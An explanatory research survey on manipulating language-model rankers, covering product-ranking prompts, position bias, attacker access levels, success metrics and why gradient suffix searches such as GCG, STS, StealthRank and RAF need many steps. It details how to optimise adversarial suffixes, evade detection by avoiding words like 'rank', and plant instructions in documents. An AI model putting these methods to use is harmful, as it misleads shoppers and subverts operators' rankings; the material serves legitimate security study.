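# Attacks on language-model rankers: why optimisation takes many steps or model access, and how well black-box methods work

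## How language models rank items, and what an attacker can see and change

A language-model ranker is a large language model that receives a query and a set of candidate items and orders the items. The items may be products, web pages or passages of text, and their text is usually written by people who gain from a high rank, such as sellers and site owners. Editing one's own text so that a language model shows it more prominently is called generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, an industry for which *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites a value of more than $80 billion. Much of this editing is ordinary copywriting, but some of it aims to raise an item's rank regardless of the item's merits, and researchers study that kind as an attack on the ranker. The item whose text the attacker edits is called the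 target item.

### One shopping query, step by step

Suppose a shopper asks for a blender. The shop may stock far more products than fit into a model's prompt, so a first stage that needs little computation, the retriever, selects candidates, and the language model reorders only those. The number of candidates varies by system. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fetched 1,000 passages with BM25, which scores a text by the words it shares with the query, and passed the top 100 to the language model. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) used candidate sets of 15, 25 or 50 films or books.

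The candidates then go into a prompt. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ranking manipulation with lists of seven to ten items, uses a typical one. It begins with fixed instructions for the model to act as a shopping assistant, followed by the shopper's request and the items, each with a number, a name and a description. It ends with an instruction to rank all the items from best to worst and output only the numbered names. The model writes its list, and ordinary software matches the names to products. Llama-3.1-8B, the main ranker in the benchmark, left the target item out of 3.6% of its lists even when nobody had edited anything, and Nimase and colleagues counted a missing item as one place below last.

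A conversational search engine works in much the same way but answers in prose. Pfrommer and colleagues rank products by the order in which the answer mentions them. With eight products, the first one mentioned scores 8, the next 7, and any product left out scores 0. A product's score varies between runs of the same query because the engine may shuffle the pages in the prompt and the model's wording changes, so the attacker tries to raise the product's average score.

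The attacker controls only the text of the target item. They may be able to append a short text (a suffix), add text at the start, or rewrite the whole description. The edited item must still be retrieved, because the ranker only ranks items that retrieval passes to it. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the page has already been retrieved, and offer preliminary evidence that their insertions barely change how a retriever represents the page.

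A product's brand name and its position in the prompt also affect its ranking. To separate these effects from that of the page text, Pfrommer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each product page to describe each of the rival products in turn. They then had models rank shuffled sets of eight products and measured how much the name, text and position each affected the result. The relative influence of these factors differed considerably between models. When a model's ranking depends heavily on the name, an attacker who can edit only the description has less influence over it.

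### Retrievers, cross-encoders and generative rankers

A dense retriever turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and compares the vectors. In the usual setup, described in *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the system embeds all its documents in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. The model runs only once per query, so the method can handle millions of documents.

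A cross-encoder reads the query and one item together and scores the pair. These scores can't be computed before the query is known, so systems tend to use cross-encoders on a short list of items. Like a dense retriever, a cross-encoder scores each item separately, so a rival item's text can't change the target's score, only whether that score is high enough to rank first.

Generative rankers are general-purpose language models that receive a ranking task as a prompt. The prompt can take four forms:

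- Pointwise: the model judges one item at a time. Yin and colleagues point out that this often needs the model's output scores, which operators of proprietary models may not expose.
- Pairwise: the model gets two items and picks the more relevant one. Ten items make 45 pairs, or 90 comparisons if each pair appears in both orders, so the cost climbs quickly.
- Setwise: the model picks the best item from a small set, and a sorting procedure combines many such picks into a ranking. Yin and colleagues used sets of four.
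- Listwise: the model gets the whole list and returns it in a new order, as in the blender example.

A language model can rank a list of items without writing out the full list. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that sorts the items by the score the model gives each item's label when it is about to write the first label in the list.

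In the pairwise, setwise and listwise forms, texts by competing sellers appear in the same prompt, next to the operator's instructions. One seller's text can therefore affect how the model treats the comparison itself. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace the weakness they study to this setup, in which the model has to compare several documents while following its instructions and does not reliably separate the two tasks.

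Results on one kind of ranker don't reliably predict results on another. Nimase and colleagues tested the same edits on language models and on a cross-encoder. How well each method worked on one kind of ranker was only loosely related to how well it worked on the other, with rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.59. For instance, adding quotations to a product's description raised its rank on all four language models but lowered it on the cross-encoder.

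### The effect of list position

The order in which the operator lists the candidates in the prompt is arbitrary, but it changes the ranking. Bito and colleagues gave three small open models the same 25 candidates in 20 different orders. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. Without any correction, tau averaged between 0.58 and 0.70 depending on the model and the data, which means two runs disagreed on about 15 to 21% of pairs on average. Random variation in the models' wording can't explain this, because the rankings were taken directly from their output probabilities.

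Studies disagree on the direction of the bias. In the film data, Llama-3.2-3B favoured items late in the list. Qiao and colleagues found the reverse in passage ranking. They moved the one relevant passage through positions 1 to 20, and existing rerankers did worse when it came late. The researchers suspect two causes: attention in these models tends to favour early text, and a retriever had sorted the training lists, so the relevant passages were mostly near the top. The sorted training lists may explain some of the disagreement, because the models Bito and colleagues used had no such ranking-specific training.

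Shopping agents that choose a single product show the same sensitivity. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three commercial models eight products in a two-row grid, with positions, prices and ratings varied at random. All three models favoured the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 was an estimated 3.4 times as likely to pick a product there as an identical one directly below it, compared with 1.4 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models differed in which columns they favoured. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. An earlier version of the Gemini model had favoured the bottom row. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference.

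For the study of attacks, a ranker's sensitivity to input order is mainly a measurement problem. An item that climbs three places after an edit may have climbed because the list was reshuffled. Nimase and colleagues address this by ranking each list in ten random orders, using the same ten before and after the edit, and taking the target's median rank. Testing only one fixed order makes it much harder to separate the effect of the text from the effect of its position.

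### What the attacker may know

Descriptions of attacks often compress the attacker's knowledge into one word, "white-box" or "black-box". At least six separate things lie behind it:

- The ranker's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. With them an attacker can compute gradients, which estimate how replacing a given token (a word or piece of a word) would raise or lower the chance of a wanted output. This is possible only if the developer has released the weights or the attacker has otherwise obtained them.
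- The output probabilities. These show whether an edit brought the target closer to first place even when its rank did not change.
- The returned order. This is all that an ordinary user sees, and it is a coarse signal: in a list of ten, an edit that almost worked and an edit that did nothing can both leave the target seventh.
- The deployed prompt, meaning the instructions and list format that the operator wraps around the items. Operators normally keep it to themselves.
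- The user's query. A seller of blenders can guess that shoppers will ask for a blender, but not in what words.
- The competing items. A seller can look up rival products, but not which of them the retriever will pick for a given query.

An attacker may have any combination of these. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights and can compute its probabilities for any prompt, but does not know the prompt a particular shop uses. Someone who sends lists to the shop's live system does not see that prompt either, but it affects every order the system returns. White-box access means the attacker has the ranker's weights, and query access means the attacker can submit lists and see only the order returned. In a no-feedback attack, the attacker writes the edit without consulting the ranker.

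Papers use "black-box" inconsistently. Qian and colleagues describe many existing attacks on neural rankers as "not fully black-box" because they need gradients or parameters. They also fault traditional black-box attacks, some for needing too many queries and others for needing an imitation of the ranker that takes substantial resources to build. Their own two attacks plant fixed instructions in a document, and neither uses the model's weights. The one they call grey-box tells the model what form of answer to give, which presupposes some knowledge of the ranking scheme. The other, which they call fully black-box, is meant to work under any scheme.

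Li and colleagues define a stricter "complete black-box" setting, in which the attacker does not know the query, the retriever or the other documents, and can't send the retriever test queries. Their attack, which hides documents rather than promoting them, meets this definition but still uses a long gradient search, run on a substitute model that the attacker controls.

The labels conflict even for a single study. Li and colleagues list the work of Pfrommer and colleagues among white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model's parameters, while Nimase and colleagues class it as black-box. The black-box label fits better because the method needs no gradients. It is a tree search in which one language model proposes texts, the ranker's output determines each text's score, and the language model revises the best ones. Unlike a no-feedback attack, it requires repeated queries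 to a ranker.

### Three measures of success

Normalised rank gain (NRG) is the number of places the target gains, divided by the list length minus one. A product that rises from eighth to second in a list of ten has an NRG of (8 − 2) / (10 − 1) = 0.67. Moving from last to first gives 1, no movement gives 0, and a fall gives a negative value. A mean NRG of 0.1 over lists of ten is an average gain of 0.9 places per target item, which may come from many small gains or a few large ones.

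Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the ranker switches to the attacked item. Yin and colleagues count a success when the model ranks the item first, and they divide by the number of trials that gave a usable answer. In one of their listwise tests, Qwen3-8B put the attacked passage first in 1,542 of 4,073 usable answers, an ASR of 37.9%. Leaving out unusable answers can raise the ASR a lot. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B gave 2,919 usable answers in 4,096 trials, and the attack succeeded in 1,595 of those answers, an ASR of 54.6%. Dividing by all trials would have given 38.9%. ASR also doesn't count partial gains, so an attack that reliably lifts an item from tenth to second scores zero.

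The third measure, nDCG@10, describes the quality of the list rather than what happens to one item. It divides the relevance grade that human assessors gave each of the top ten results by log₂(rank + 1), adds up these values, and divides the sum by the highest sum any ordering could reach. If the only relevant document ranks third, nDCG@10 is 1 / log₂(4) = 0.5; if it ranks first, the value is 1. An attack lowers nDCG@10 when it pushes relevant documents down. Yin and colleagues note that an attack can succeed by ASR without changing nDCG@10 if the promoted document and the one it displaces are equally irrelevant.

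### The claim under examination

In February 2026, Yin and colleagues ended a survey of related work by writing that optimisation-based attacks on rankers "often rely on complex iterative procedures or white-box access to the underlying models". They were referring to StealthRank and RAF, which both use gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix. Their own experiments study fixed instructions planted in documents, so they do not test this claim.

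The remark joins two requirements with an "or", but they should be treated separately. The first is the number of steps, which depends on whether an attacker needs a long search to find an effective text or can write one in a single attempt. The second is access, which could mean the ranker's weights, only the order it returns, or neither. The methods that Nimase and colleagues ran side by side show that the two requirements vary independently. In the table below, STS is another gradient method, and the tree search is adapted from the one that Pfrommer and colleagues used.

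| Attack | What it uses from the ranker | Search for each target item |
|---|---|---|
| RAF | weights | 300 steps |
| STS | weights | 500 steps |
| StealthRank | weights | 2,000 steps |
| Tree search | returned order | at most 72 candidate texts |
| Suffix written by a language model | nothing | one call |
| Rewriting in a fixed style | nothing | one call |

The tree search is iterative but doesn't need the model's weights. On average it stopped after 37 candidates, each ranked in two list orders. The methods in the last two rows need neither iteration nor access to the weights. Experiments are needed to establish whether such edits change the ranking enough to count as effective, and why the gradient methods need hundreds of steps even with access to the weights.

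## Why the search for an effective text takes many steps

The gradient methods in the table above repeatedly change the suffix to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the ranker becomes more likely to name the target item first. They need many steps mainly because text consists of separate tokens, and the effect of each token depends on the others.

### The attacker's loss

The target's rank is too coarse a signal to serve as the loss. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, where they introduced STS, use a probability instead: how likely the ranker is to begin its list with "1." and the target's name. Call this string y, the suffix s, and the order in which the prompt lists the candidates π. The loss for one list order is

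ℓ(s, π) = −log p(y | s, π)

A language model assigns a probability to each token given everything before it, so p(y | s, π) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y. The loss is zero when the ranker is certain to name the target first, and it grows without limit as the probability of that approaches zero. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of loss and introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search that STS relies on. There, y was the opening of an answer that a safety-trained model would normally refuse to give.

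A seller can't choose the list order, so the suffix has to work on average over m orders:

L(s) = −(1/m) · [log p(y | s, π₁) + log p(y | s, π₂) + … + log p(y | s, πₘ)]

Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so in practice the m orders are a small sample. An attacker who doesn't know how shoppers will phrase their request can average over several likely queries in the same way.

Suppose an edit raises the probability of y from 0.1% to 1%. The ranker still puts another product first in almost every run, and the target may well stay seventh. But the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so the attacker knows to keep the edit. However, this loss measures only the chance of first place, so an edit that would lift the target from tenth to third may barely change it.

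### The number of possible suffixes

The Llama 3.1 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, set every suffix to 30 tokens when they compared their method, RAF, with StealthRank and STS. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are 128,000³⁰ possible suffixes of that length, or roughly 10¹⁵³. There are 30 × 127,999 ways to change one token of an existing suffix, or about 3.8 million, and about 7 trillion ways to change two at once.

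These numbers make the search hard only because each token's effect on the loss depends on the other tokens. If each token contributed a fixed amount, the attacker could choose the best token for each position separately and find the best suffix with 3.8 million tests. Instead, the attacker would have to repeat all those tests after every change. Zou and colleagues call testing every single-token change infeasible even once, so their method, GCG, tests only a few hundred.

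### Greedy coordinate gradient, step by step

A gradient describes how the loss responds to very small changes in the input. Text doesn't allow such changes, since no token lies halfway between "quiet" and "sturdy". But the model converts each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding, by looking it up in a table. The lookup gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication also works for in-between values, such as 0.99 of "quiet" and 0.01 of "sturdy", so the attacker can compute a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector.

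This gradient yields an estimate for every possible swap. Let gₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position t, and let e(i) be the embedding of token i. Replacing the current token x with token i then changes the loss by approximately

ΔL ≈ gₜ · [e(i) − e(x)]

One backward pass through the model gives gₜ for all positions, and a multiplication by the embedding table turns these into estimates for all 3.8 million swaps. Each GCG step then goes as follows:

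1. Compute the gradient for the current suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the lowest estimated loss. Zou and colleagues set k to 256.
3. Draw a batch of swaps at random from the shortlists, each of which changes one token at one position. Their batch size was 512.
4. Run the model on each changed text and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the text with the lowest loss and return to the first instruction.

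Zou and colleagues optimised a 20-token suffix for 500 steps. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Faster-GCG* that, at 512 exact tests per step, this takes 256,000 tests.

The attack uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to put through the exact test, so the gradient does not need to be accurate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the exact test but predicts the gradient from the model's internal state instead of computing it with a backward pass.

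The design of the search greatly affects its success rate. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B output an exact given string, and GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings. AutoPrompt, an older method that is almost identical but tests swaps at only one position, chosen in advance, succeeded for 25% with the same batch size. PEZ and GBDA, which use continuous optimisation to handle the discreteness of text, never succeeded.

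### A worked example

Suppose the suffix has two words and the vocabulary has three. The table gives the loss for each of the nine possible suffixes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| First word | Second word: quiet | Second word: sturdy | Second word: compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| sturdy | 3.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| compact | 4.4 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

The search starts at "quiet quiet", with a loss of 4.0. Four single-word swaps are possible, and the gradient gives an estimate for each:

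| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| First word to "compact" | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Second word to "sturdy" | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| First word to "sturdy" | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Second word to "compact" | +0.3 | +0.3 |

An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would choose "compact quiet" and make the loss worse. With a shortlist of three, GCG drops the swap ranked last by gradient and computes the exact loss for the other three. It then picks "sturdy quiet", which ranked third by gradient but has the lowest loss of the three, at 3.1.

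Swaps that each lower the loss on their own can raise it when made together, so making several at once may not save time. Putting "sturdy" first lowers the loss by 0.9, and putting it second lowers the loss by 0.4. If these effects added up, "sturdy sturdy" would have a loss of 2.7. Its actual loss is 4.5, which is higher than the starting loss of 4.0.

From "sturdy quiet", the best swap changes the second word to "compact", which brings the loss to 2.6. The same swap would have raised the loss one step earlier. From "sturdy compact", every one-word swap raises the loss, even though "compact sturdy" has a loss of only 1.2. The search has reached a local minimum, a text that no single swap improves.

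GCG can sometimes escape, because it keeps the best swap in the batch even when that swap raises the loss. If it tests all four swaps, it goes back to "sturdy quiet" and then forward again, indefinitely. If the random draw leaves out the step back, it moves to "compact compact" and from there to "compact sturdy". *Faster-GCG*, by Li and colleagues, reports that about 6% of GCG's tests in real runs repeated a suffix it had already tested.

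### Why one step is not enough

The simplest reason is that each GCG step changes only one token. Kumar and Lakkaraju start from a row of asterisks, and replacing 30 of them takes at least 30 steps. The search takes hundreds of steps because it usually has to change some positions more than once.

The search takes many steps partly because the gradient estimate is local. The estimate extends a straight line from the current token, and its error tends to grow with the distance between the old and new embeddings. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make language models misbehave, restricts its search to nearby tokens for this reason. In continuous optimisation, the attacker could take a shorter step whenever the linear estimate was inaccurate. As Li and colleagues point out in *Someone Hid It!*, a GCG step has no adjustable size, because the attacker either replaces a token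 or doesn't.

In *Faster-GCG*, Li and colleagues compared the gradient's ordering of shortlisted tokens with the ordering by exact loss, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Over 640 samples the coefficient was 0.044, so the gradient's order within the shortlist was close to worthless. The gradient may still help choose the shortlist, which this measurement doesn't cover. Penalising distant tokens raised the coefficient to 0.285. Together with better sampling and a record of suffixes already tested, this let them cut the number of exact tests from 256,000 to 32,000. Much of the usual search is therefore due to GCG's inefficiency rather than to the problem itself, though 32,000 tests is still a long search.

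The interaction between tokens is harder to fix. Every accepted swap changes the gradient at all the other positions, so the attacker has to compute it again. The result also depends on where the search began. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used GCG to find texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of a model. Searches run in parallel from different starting texts often ended with very different losses.

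A changing list order makes the exact test unreliable as well. A search that tests on a single order may find a suffix that works only for that order. Kumar and Lakkaraju optimised a text for one product on a fixed order and then shuffled the list. The product's rank improved in about 40% of trials and stayed the same in about 60%. For a second product, the fixed-order text hurt about as often as it helped. They got better results by drawing a new order at every step. However, each step then selects the best swap for its own order, and a later step may undo it. Averaging over several orders within each step makes the comparison steadier but multiplies the number of model runs.

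Many attackers also want the suffix to read naturally, which adds a second loss. Xing and colleagues use −log p(token | description and suffix so far), which is high when a language model assigns the token a low probability. The tokens that improve the rank most may not read well. Xing and colleagues report that with fixed weights on the two losses, the search favoured either rank or readability and failed to find the best text, so they adjust the weights during the search. Cardoso and colleagues face the same conflict in their own task, and gradually increase the penalty for unnatural text as the search proceeds.

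### What the returned order reveals

An attacker without the model's weights can't compute the gradient, and so can't use it to shortlist promising changes to the text. If the ranker returns only an order, the attacker can't compute the exact loss either and has only the target's position to judge each change by.

Information theory limits how much a position can reveal. In a list of ten, the target can take one of ten places or be missing, so each answer carries at most log₂(11) ≈ 3.5 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Specifying one particular 30-token suffix from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes 30 × log₂(128,000) ≈ 509 bits. An attacker would therefore need about 147 queries to single out that suffix, even if every answer were as informative as possible. The order of the other nine items adds some information, but mostly about the rivals.

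An answer carries much less than 3.5 bits on average, because the outcomes are far from equally likely. Kumar and Lakkaraju found that, for one product, even a fully optimised text left the rank unchanged in 60% of shuffled lists, so swapping a single token will usually change nothing. Suppose that 95% of such swaps leave the target where it was and the rest are spread evenly over the other ten outcomes. An answer then carries about 0.45 bits on average, and identifying one suffix would take more than 1,100 queries. Noise from shuffled lists and varying output further reduces the information in each answer.

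An attacker with access to the model can use one backward pass to estimate roughly how each of the 3.8 million swaps would change the loss, then test swaps exactly and detect even small improvements. If the attacker sees only the returned order, a search over single tokens uses most of its queries on swaps that produce the same order.

### Optimising from rankings alone

Rankings can still be useful for optimisation. *Adapting Zeroth Order Algorithms for Comparison-Based Optimization* (2022) builds on the observation that many gradient-free methods use function values only to sort a few trial points or pick the best one. Such methods need only comparisons. The final choice in each GCG step also needs only comparisons, since it picks the lowest of 512 losses.

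*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) also gives guarantees for this type of search, for the case where the optimiser can't evaluate the function and learns only which of its trial points are best. The method tries several random points close to the current one and averages the differences between the better and worse points. On average, this gives a downhill direction. After T rounds, the smallest gradient found so far is at most of order √(d/T), where d is the number of dimensions, so guaranteeing a point half as steep takes about four times as many rounds.

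Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm*, extends this to functions with random noise. His method moves towards the best quarter of the trial points and away from the worst quarter. It needs on the order of d/ε² queries to come within a tolerance ε of a flat point. This matches the best known results for methods that see the actual values, not just their order.

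These guarantees don't apply to an attack on a ranker, because both proofs assume a smooth function on a continuous space. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, the error in the estimated direction vanishes only as the trial points move closer to the current one. With text, the attacker can't move them closer than the nearest alternative token, which is a fixed distance away. Optimising the embeddings instead would produce vectors that correspond to no token, and the attacker would still have to turn them back into text. It would also take many queries, because the query count grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and a 30-token suffix in Llama-3.1-8B has 30 × 4,096 = 122,880 dimensions.

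The feedback also differs. In both papers, the trial points are sorted against one another, which shows which of two similar points is better. A shop's ranker instead compares one version of the target with rival products, and often puts two versions in the same place. Tang and colleagues note that human judges similarly struggle to rank images that are too alike, and advise against making the trial points too close. For functions with many local minima, the guarantee is only that the search reaches a flat point, which may be a poor local minimum like "sturdy compact" in the example.

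Results on discrete problems, which are closer to the attacker's situation, are mixed. In *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity*, Doerr and Winzen (2011) studied searches for a hidden string of n bits. In one problem, ONEMAX, the value of a guess is the number of correct bits. A search given only the ranking of its guesses needs on the order of n/log n guesses, the same as one given their values. In the other problem, each bit counts twice as much as the next, so a single value reveals much about which bits are right. A search given the values needs at most on the order of log n guesses, while one given only rankings needs on the order of n. For a string of 1,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly ten guesses compared with a thousand.

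The lower limit for rankings comes from the same kind of counting as the 147 queries above. The survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) derives a limit of order n/log n because the search has to learn n bits. Both of Doerr and Winzen's problems are much simpler than a ranker, though, because a correct bit always helps, whatever the other bits are. They show that a search without the values can need anywhere from no extra queries to exponentially more, but we can't tell from them where a language model falls in that range.

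### Searching among texts that already persuade

The search described so far is over arbitrary tokens, and nearly all of the 10¹⁵³ possible suffixes are gibberish. An attacker can instead ask a language model for persuasive product copy and search only among its answers. If a writer has an effective choice of about 20 tokens at each point in a fluent sentence, there are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, fluent suffixes of 30 tokens.

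This is still an enormous number, but any suffix that raises the rank enough will do, so the number of attempts needed depends on how common such suffixes are among the candidates. If one in 20 works, an attacker who tries candidates at random needs 20 attempts on average. With 72 attempts, the most that the tree search in the table above makes, the chance of finding at least one would be 97.5%. If half of them work, one or two attempts are usually enough and feedback hardly matters. For arbitrary tokens, the share may be so small that random attempts are hopeless, and gradients are then worth computing.

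Work on other tasks suggests that narrowing the candidates helps. Cardoso and colleagues begin with a beam search, which extends several texts in parallel with tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeps the best texts. After that, only 25 steps of token swaps were enough for their method to outperform GCG at activating internal features of Gemma 2 2B. They had the model's weights and exact scores throughout, so the result supports starting from likely text but doesn't show that an attacker could succeed with only rankings.

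*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) tests more directly whether gradients can improve a good phrase. It attacks language models that grade or compare texts, a task close to ranking. The study first found short phrases by greedy search, without gradients, and then tried to improve them with GCG. For the two phrases aimed at judges that score one text at a time, GCG worsened the average rank of the attacked texts from 1.03 to 2.42 and from 1.07 to 3.56, where 1 is best. These phrases had almost no room to improve. The two phrases aimed at judges that compare texts had more room, with average ranks of 7.96 and 3.16, but GCG only moved them to 7.88 and 3.18. Because the greedy search was also iterative, the experiment is better evidence on whether attacks need the model's weights than on whether they need many steps.

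A narrower search can also miss the strongest texts. *Faster-GCG* criticises attacks on safety training that rely on a model's ability to follow instructions, because without an explicit search over tokens they are less able to find effective suffixes systematically. This may not matter to a seller, who can benefit from moving up three places even if some unreadable string would have reached first place. Whether ordinary persuasive prose can achieve that much depends on how strongly the ranker responds to wording, which can't be determined from the number of possible suffixes.

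## Experiments with access to the ranker's weights

Three studies from 2024 to 2026 used gradients to write a suffix for a product and then measured how far the product rose. In each, the researchers had the ranker's weights, wrote the prompt themselves, and knew the query and all the competing products. A successful attack proves that an effective text exists for a given model, prompt and list, but not that an outsider without this knowledge could find it, or that it would still work if the operator reworded the prompt. A failed attack doesn't prove that no effective text exists, because a better search might have found one.

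### STS: two coffee machines

Kumar and Lakkaraju made up a catalogue of ten coffee machines and had Llama-2 answer a shopper who wanted an affordable one. They tried to promote ColdBrew Master, which cost $199 and almost never appeared in the model's recommendations, and QuickBrew Express, which cost $89 and usually came second. They ran GCG, the token-swapping search described above, for 2,000 iterations on each product.

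ColdBrew Master reached first place after about 100 iterations. QuickBrew Express started much higher, but it dropped for a few iterations before rising and took about 1,000 to settle at the top. Two products are too few to show much about which items are hard to promote. In 200 runs with and without the finished suffix, both products came first far more often with it. In one sample answer, Llama-2 put the $199 machine first, called it relatively inexpensive, and left out a French press that cost $29.

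That answer named only three of the ten products. Kumar and Lakkaraju rank any product missing from the answer below the whole list, so a product can gain many places at once just by being mentioned.

These results come from a single list order, and much of the benefit disappeared on shuffled lists. Across 200 shuffled lists, suffixes optimised with a new order at every iteration raised both products' ranks far more often than the fixed-order suffixes did, and rarely lowered them. This test recorded only whether the rank improved, worsened or stayed the same, not how many places the products gained.

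The study shows that effective suffixes exist for two products, one query and one model, and that some still work when the list order changes. The suffixes were strings of word fragments and symbols that shoppers would notice.

### StealthRank: energy and noise

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, looked for suffixes that raise the rank and also read naturally. They describe the goal with an energy function, which gives every text a number that is lower for better texts. The name comes from physics, where systems tend to settle into states of low energy. Their function adds three terms:

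E(y) = 50 · E_rank(y) + 1 · E_fluency(y) + 5 · E_words(y)

- E_rank is the same kind of loss that STS uses.
- E_fluency compares the tokens that the language model expects at each position with the tokens that the suffix currently favours. It is low when the two agree.
- E_words penalises words that would give the attack away, such as "rank", "top" and "recommend". The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward these words, but the text describes a penalty and the results fit one.

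StealthRank doesn't swap tokens to lower the energy. It represents the suffix as a table of scores, called logits, with one score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a 30-token suffix and the Llama 3.1 vocabulary, that makes about 3.8 million scores. Unlike tokens, scores can change by any amount, so the search can follow the gradient in small steps. Each step is

new scores = old scores − η · (gradient of E) + random noise

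where η, the step size, is 0.03. Without the noise this would be ordinary gradient descent, which tends to stop at the nearest local minimum. The noise sometimes pushes the search uphill and out of such a minimum.

This method is called Langevin dynamics, after a model of how particles move in a fluid. If the noise stays constant and matches the step size, the search eventually visits each state with a probability proportional to exp(−E), so it spends most of its time at low energies. Tang and colleagues instead lower the noise setting in stages, from 1 at the start to 0.01 at iteration 1,500 of 2,000. The search explores widely at first and ends close to ordinary gradient descent.

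The attacker then turns the scores into text by taking the highest-scoring token at each position. If one position ends up as 51% "sturdy" and 49% "compact", the low energy may depend on the mixture, but the text will contain only "sturdy". Xing and colleagues report a StealthRank run for a book in which the decoded suffix put the book seventh at the start, first after 299 iterations and ninth after 999, even though the loss on the scores kept falling. Tang and colleagues give two examples in which changing a single token or word fragment took a product from first place to not being mentioned.

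The StealthRank experiments used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and lists of ten books, cameras or coffee machines. Each product in a list was the target in turn. The target was listed last during optimisation, then tested both there and in a random position. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an average rank of 1.0 to 1.2 when listed last and 1.0 to 1.8 when placed at random. The weakest results were for books on Vicuna-7B, with average ranks of 4.6 and 4.3 respectively. Lists of eight products from a second dataset gave similar results.

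In the same tests on Llama-3.1-8B, STS averaged 2.7 to 4.4. But Tang and colleagues let STS test only 20 candidate texts per iteration, compared with the 512 that Zou and colleagues used for GCG, so some of StealthRank's lead may come from this limit. The abstract of *StealthRank* in the ICML 2026 listing repeats the claim that the method consistently outperforms earlier attacks.

A further experiment removed or reweighted parts of the energy function, using coffee machines and Llama-3.1-8B. Among suffixes that reached first place late in the search, 62% contained words from the banned list when only the rank term was used, compared with 6% when all three terms were used. The average rank hardly differed, at 1.6 and 1.2 respectively, so banning these words didn't noticeably weaken the attack. With only the rank term, the gradient search often ended with words like "rank" and "recommend",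 which resemble an instruction to the model. The starting text may have encouraged this, since Tang and colleagues get it by asking a model for text that would put the product at the top.

### RAF: one token at a time

Rank Anything First (RAF), which Xing and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, goes back to choosing actual tokens, so it has no scores to convert into text at the end. It writes the suffix from left to right. For each new position, the search works as follows:

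1. Put a random token in the position and compute the gradient of the target loss, which is the same kind of loss as in STS.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how well each token in the vocabulary would promote the target. Combine this estimate with how natural the token would be as the next word, and shortlist the best 512.
3. Compute the exact target loss and readability loss for every token on the shortlist.
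4. Combine the two losses and draw a token at random, favouring those with a low combined loss.
5. Repeat from the gradient step until the same token comes out best again or the loss stops changing. Then fix the token and move to the next position.

The random draw is meant to keep the search out of poor local minima. But RAF never revisits a token it has fixed, so it can't correct an early choice that turns out badly.

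Xing and colleagues say the optimisation takes "a few steps", but each step takes a lot of computation. If each of the 300 steps in the benchmark by Nimase and colleagues tests 512 tokens, finding one suffix takes 153,600 exact tests. That is still a long search, though shorter than the 256,000 tests for standard GCG.

### The entropy-based weight

The combined loss in the fourth instruction is

L = 40 · L_target + w · L_read

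L_read, as before, is the negative log probability of the token given the text so far. Its weight w changes from position to position:

w = 2 · (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and reaches its maximum, H_max, when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, H_max is ln(128,000), or about 11.8.

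If the text so far ends in "stainless", the model may assign a probability close to 1 to "steel" as the next word. H is then close to 0 and w is close to 2. If instead 1,000 different tokens are equally likely, H is ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 and w is about 0.8. The attack therefore has more freedom where many words would fit, because readability counts for less there than where an odd word would stand out.

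Suppose a candidate token is 9,000 times less probable than the most natural token. Its readability loss is then ln(9,000) ≈ 9.1 higher. When w is 2, the unusual token gets the better combined score only if it lowers the target loss by more than 2 × 9.1 / 40 ≈ 0.46. When w is 0.8, a reduction of about 0.18 is enough.

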